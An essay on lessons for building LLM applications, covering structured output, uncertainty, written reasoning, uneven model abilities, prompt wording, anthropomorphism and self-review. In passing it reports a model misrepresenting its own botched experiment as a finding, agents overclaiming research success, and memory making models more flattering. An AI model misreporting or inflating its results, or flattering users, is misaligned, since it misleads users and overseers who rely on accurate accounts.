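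A parser also catches only errors in form. A booking for Portland, Maine, is valid JSON even if the user meant Oregon. A schema can catch a missing city or a date in the wrong format, but not that mistake. Maeda presented the parser as an example of law 6, but the law as Microsoft explained it is about uncertainty over what the user intended, which a parser can't detect.

Built-in structured output has since made much of this work unnecessary. Willison (2025) added the feature to his command-line tool LLM in February 2025, with support for Anthropic's and Google's models, and describes it in *Structured data extraction from unstructured content using LLM schemas*. In his example, the user specifies a name, a whole-number age and a short biography, and asks the model to "invent a cool dog". The reply is JSON with those three fields, describing a four-year-old husky-corgi cross called Zylo.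 In the strictest versions of structured output, software prevents the model from generating text that would break the schema, so a complete reply is always valid.

Builders who have this feature no longer need to start the JSON themselves, and they rarely need to send back a syntax error. They still have to handle replies that stop early and values that are wrong, which a schema can even cause. Zylo's made-up age is harmless because the user asked for an invention. But if a program used the same schema on a notice about a real lost dog, and the notice gave no age, the model would have to make up a number. The schema should allow "unknown" so that the program can still pass the model's uncertainty upwards.

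### Whether a model notices that it is unsure

Law 6 works only if a model can tell when it is likely to be wrong, which Microsoft took for granted in 2023. Asking the user questions can prevent mistakes, but a program that asks about everything is tiresome. Suppose answering a question takes the user one minute and fixing a wrong guess takes 20. Asking is worthwhile when the chance of a wrong guess is above 1 in 20, or 5%. The threshold should be much lower when booking a nonrefundable flight.

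To apply a threshold like this, a program needs a fairly accurate estimate of that chance. A confidence score of 0.97 is useful only if about 97 of every 100 answers with that score are right. The conversion stage in *The Seventh Layer* made the research agent's confidence labels consistent but could not make the underlying scores accurate.

Tests can also discourage models from admitting doubt. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero, so training a model to do well on the test teaches it to guess. If the test also took off a point for each wrong answer, the same guess would average minus 0.8 points, and "I don't know" would score better.

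A model may have little basis for flagging some of its mistakes as uncertain. "Portland" has two obvious meanings, so a capable model has a fair chance of detecting the ambiguity. It is probably harder for a model to detect that it is falling back on familiar rules, a tendency Thimmaiah and colleagues found in 2026. This tendency can produce a wrong answer with no sign of uncertainty, though their accuracy figures don't measure whether the models would have reported uncertainty if asked.

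Builders can also estimate a model's uncertainty by asking it the same question several times at a temperature above zero and checking how much the answers disagree. This catches random errors better than systematic ones, which are likely to produce the same wrong answer each time. Before a payment or a deletion, code can require the user's confirmation, however confident the model's reply sounds.

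## How far to reason about a model as if it were a person

Asking whether a model knows when it is unsure already treats it a little like a person. Laws 5 and 8 encourage this habit. Law 5, "Ask Smart to Get Smart", would also be good advice for talking to a human expert, and Law 8, "Hard for you is hard for the model", has builders use their own sense of difficulty as a guide. Law 9, however, warns against imagining a mind inside the model. Schillace told Latent Space that a model is "absolutely not a human being", but that asking how he would solve a problem himself was often a good way to design the program.

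### The experiment behind law 8

Law 8 came from a question in *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which describes a way of prompting a model to alternate between written reasoning and actions such as searching Wikipedia. The paper tests this method partly on questions that need several facts in sequence. One example is how high the land is in the area that the eastern part of the Colorado orogeny, an episode of mountain building, extends into. To answer it, the model has to find out that this area is the High Plains and then look up their elevation.

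Schillace tried to get GPT-4 to answer one of the paper's questions on its own. As he remembered it, the question was what year the author of a certain book had lived in a certain country, and the answer was 2000. He wanted only the year, because he was treating the model as one module in a pipeline and its output would go to the next module. However he worded the prompt, GPT-4 returned a paragraph of reasoning.

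He concluded that the model needed to write the paragraph because it could only "think out loud", since all it did was generate text. So he left the first prompt unchanged and passed the paragraph to a second prompt, which asked the model to read it and report only the answer. By his account this worked every time, though he did not say how often he tried it. The second prompt made extracting the answer reliable but did not improve the reasoning, so if the paragraph had concluded 1998, the model would still have reported 1998.

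Writing out the steps helps because a model produces text one token at a time and does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token. If the year has to come first, the model must identify the author, recall where the author lived and match the dates in one calculation. Writing the author's name first makes the next step easier, because the name becomes part of the input for everything that follows.

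Early models often made poor use of written reasoning. In Yao and colleagues' tests, Google's PaLM model got 28.7% of the multi-step questions right when it answered directly and 29.4% when it reasoned in writing first. On a test of checking factual claims, reasoning lowered its score slightly, from 57.1% to 56.3%. In a sample of the multi-step answers that the researchers read by hand, 14% of the correct answers that came from written reasoning alone contained invented facts or reasoning. This is a reason not to treat a model's written reasoning as a faithful account of how it reached its answer.

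Developers have since trained reasoning models to write at length before they reply. An earlier set of Komoroske's notes, *Bits and Bobs 2/18/25* (2025), describes the advantage as "open ended space to reason", because a model can reason further by writing more, without having to be larger. These models usually keep the reasoning separate from the reply, so a program can get only the year, and Schillace's second prompt is rarely necessary. With a model that lacks this feature, a builder can get a similar effect by putting a "reasoning" field before the "answer" field in structured output. If the answer comes first, the model commits to it and then writes a justification.

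### Whether people and models find the same things hard

Law 8 is that tasks that are hard for people are also hard for the model. The advice that goes with it is to break hard tasks into easier steps. The claim about difficulty has not held up. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics problems. According to OpenAI's release announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model had already helped to solve mathematical problems that had long gone unsolved.

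Models of the same generation fall short on ordinary office work. The research group Epoch AI tested six of them on tasks from its staff's work, and none met the standard for employees on any task, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) summarizes an earlier round, in which the two leading models met 65% of the grading criteria on average. One of them, Claude Fable 5.1, produced a cluttered chart despite having plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style, while a human designer given the same task made a clean, simple one.

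The results make models look slightly worse than they are, because removing tasks that models do well raises the share of failures. Epoch had already removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. The remaining failures are still hard to predict from what people find difficult.

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls this unevenness "jaggedness". From a single prompt, Fable 5.2 turned a tiny keyboard with light-up keys into a games console, although he knew of no public instructions for this. It had to work out how to control the lights, knob and joystick from the code of two other programs. He also asked it to recreate a demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. When asked to explain why a poem's rhythm or choice of words mattered, it wrote confident readings without considering what Auden had said on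 the subject. Most people would find checking Auden's opinions much easier than reprogramming the keyboard.

How clearly someone can define success at a task may predict a model's performance better than how hard people find the task. Hong and colleagues found that models did better at well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that required judgement. A proof checker can automatically accept or reject a proof, and a developer can train a model on thousands of these results, but there is no similar checker for whether a chart is easy to read.

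How hard a task is for people is also a poor guide to how hard it will be for models next year. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions. People can work them out by exploring, but they were very hard for earlier models. Latent Space reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on them in September 2026. In OpenAI's announcement, Greg Kamradt of the foundation that runs the test said the model used its moves more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels.

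The advice to break tasks into steps has held up better than the claim. Schillace gave it because model calls were expensive and people were trying to do everything in one prompt, repeatedly adjusting the wording. Reasoning models now do much of the splitting themselves. The remaining advantage of separate steps is that code or a person can check the work between them.

In one of Epoch's tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A separate step that examined the empty runs before GPT-6 Astra drew conclusions could have caught the mistake.

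Splitting a task into steps can also do harm. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a test from August 2026 in which the best model fully solved only 3% of the tasks. The stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details that could be found only by combining several sources. If each step sees only one source, no step can catch such details. A builder should split a task where there is a result to check, but keep sources that must be combined in the same step.

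### What makes a question smart

Microsoft explained law 5 by saying that models are "well educated" but lack context and initiative, so anyone who wants more than a generic answer has to put more into the question.

In 2024 Schillace explained this by comparing GPT-4 to a person who had spent centuries reading every book available. He said a prompt aims the model's attention at one part of a huge, strangely connected space, so a simplistic question points it at a simplistic part. This is an analogy. A model does represent text as long lists of numbers, which can be treated as positions in a space with thousands of dimensions, but Schillace did not identify any simplistic region in it. More plainly, models learn to continue text the way similar text continued in their training data. A vague question about the heart resembles the start of a leaflet, so the model tends to continue it like one,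 whereas a question in a cardiologist's vocabulary tends to get an answer closer to a discussion between cardiologists.

Law 5 does not distinguish between a question that contains more information and one that is only better worded. Someone who asks why a website is slow will get a list of the usual causes. If they add that the server is in Ireland, the customers are in Australia and every page has four megabytes of photographs, the model can say which causes probably matter. Models will still need those facts however capable they become, but wording should matter less as they get better at working out what people mean.

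Small changes in wording could have surprisingly large effects on older models. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) found that ReAct was sensitive to trivial changes in the prompt's worked examples, such as replacing words with synonyms, although Yao and colleagues had described the method as robust to the choice of prompt. In a text game about household tasks, most of ReAct's success came from how closely the examples resembled the task. A builder who improved such a prompt may have done so by making the examples more like the task rather than by asking a smarter question.

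More recent evidence suggests that the popular trick of giving a model a role to play does little for its scientific judgement. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated research ideas that models had derived from the scientists' own papers. Prompting a model to act as a scientist brought only marginal gains, as did looking up related material for it. Adding text to a prompt, even relevant text, is therefore not always useful. The experiment covers one demanding kind of work, and wording may matter more elsewhere.

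Mollick gave Fable 5.2 very loose requests. He asked for "the most impressive thing" he could share with his readers and told the model to be "amazingly clever". It made a video entirely with code, which he judged to be at the level of a human expert. When he asked for a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year, the model screened 22 ideas, chose a service for equipment sales reps and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the service's first issues. Microsoft's point about initiative is out of date for models like this, and they can now find some of the context themselves.

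Models still can't look up what a particular user will like. Mollick asked for a fun and engaging Auden course, but the first version was an "accurate and joyless" fifteen-week website with tests. The second was a children's game about ringing bells. He wondered whether the model was at fault or he was, for not specifying what he wanted. A smarter question would probably have saved him a round or two, mainly by telling the model about his taste.

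### Seeing a mind in the model

Schillace warns in law 9 that fluent text produces a reaction similar to pareidolia, the quick, automatic reaction that makes people see a face in an electric socket. They still see the face when they remember that it is a socket. *You've never talked to a language model* (2023) gave a similar warning a month before the laws were published, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot was in the news. The essay calls it a "basic category error" to think that a chatbot user is talking to some entity.

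Schillace compared conversing with a model to watching claymation, in which animators photograph a clay figure, move it slightly and photograph it again. The viewer's mind joins the photographs into continuous movement. In the same way, a user joins separate model calls into a conversation with somebody.

*Chatting Alone* demonstrates this with OpenAI's programming interface. A user introduces himself as Alex and asks the model what his name is. To get the right answer, the program has to send the whole conversation again, including the introduction. Anyone who read that transcript could have answered. A program could send each message to a different model, and the user might not notice.

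The claymation comparison is about what connects one call to the next. It leaves open whether anything like thought happens during a call. Schillace was also loose with the language of minds, and called GPT-4 "this vast mind" less than three minutes before he brought up claymation.

His aphorism "bots are docs", which he was already using in 2024, presumably makes the same point. The lasting part of a chatbot is a document containing its instructions, the conversation so far and any stored notes. Schillace used the phrase again in two letters in July 2025. One is subtitled "Context is king, and bots are docs", and the other is about a "strong tendency to get confused by the behavior of LLMs".

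Thinking of a chatbot as a document suggests what to do when it keeps returning to a wrong idea. Arguing adds more text about the idea to the next prompt, so it is often better to delete the passage or start again with a clean copy, neither of which would work on a person. Later that month Schillace also wrote about the effect on users, in a letter called "AI might be the fentanyl of parasocial relationships". Parasocial relationships are one-sided attachments, like those of fans to celebrities.

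### Whether a model can judge its own work

The second half of law 9, "the model can be used against itself", treats the model's lack of memory as an advantage. Microsoft pointed out that nobody would ask a person to look for bugs or malicious code in something they had just written. It argued that a model can do this because it does not know where the code came from and so cannot lie about it. Microsoft conceded that the model might make the same kind of mistake both times. It suggested using models to monitor code for safety, help with testing and filter generated content.

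This argument addresses dishonesty better than it addresses bias. A model can favour its own text even with no record of having written it, because the same tendencies affect both what it writes and how it rates text. Models can also often recognize their own text, so Microsoft's assumption that a model has no information about where the code came from may be wrong.

Models can also be poor judges of other work. In Evans's study, even the leading models' ratings agreed only weakly with the scientists' ratings. A fairly small model trained on the scientists' ratings did up to 27% better, so the leading models probably did poorly because they had not learned what these scientists valued, not because they lacked general ability.

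Models may also overrate what they have achieved. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) is subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". It describes a test in which agents tried to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. Their best attempts produced 15% of the paper's improvement.

A model seems to review its own work better when it can compare that work with something external. For the Auden course, Fable 5.2 used some agents to criticize the text and others to check its factual claims against the sources. Mollick then checked the result himself and with other advanced models, and found no major errors. But Fable did not detect that its first version was dull. A builder can therefore use a model to check its own facts against a source or its own code against tests, but a person is the safer judge on questions of taste.

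Law 9 also assumed that models forget, and many products now give them a memory. *LLM enshittification mechanism #1* (2026) describes AI companies adding memory to make their chatbots more personal, and complains that the memory sometimes confuses GPT-5.2. By March 2026 Anthropic had a page, quoted in Willison's *llm-memory* (2026), about importing memory into Claude. The Hallucination HQ's *Your AI has opinions about you* (2026), a newsletter summary of a TechCrunch story, mentions research in which memory tools made models less accurate and more inclined to flatter, which would make them worse at finding faults in a user's work.

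This memory is still text that a program adds to the prompt, so a builder can leave it out. A review in a fresh session, with the code and requirements but not the earlier conversation, is close to the conditions Microsoft assumed in 2023. An agent with access to the whole project needs more care, because it may find its own notes or a change history that names the AI tool behind each edit. Removing these clues hides the code's origin, but the reviewer still has the same tendencies as the writer.

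Schillace's team has found one way to give a reviewer different priorities. His 2026 letter *Cranky Old Sam* describes a "crusty old engineer" agent that his engineers built to review designs, pointing out bad patterns and suggesting better approaches rather than hunting for bugs. When he complained that the team made things too complicated, they told him to build his own version that focused on simplicity. He did so in three prompts. In the first, he asked for something like the existing agent and supplied the name. In the second, he approved the proposed design and told the model to copy the older agent's structure. In the third, he asked it to set up a private repository for the code and share it with a colleague. He then forgot about the agent until his engineers began praising it a week later.

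The reviewer's character includes a standard to judge by, that simple is better, although the man's name and bad temper seem to invite the mistake that law 9 warns against. This standard may be why the character helped when the scientist role in Evans's study did so little, since "scientist" does not specify what to object to. Schillace thought the value came from "just encoding that perspective", though he admitted that the agent was popular partly because it was funny, and that the whole thing might have been "a lucky bounce".
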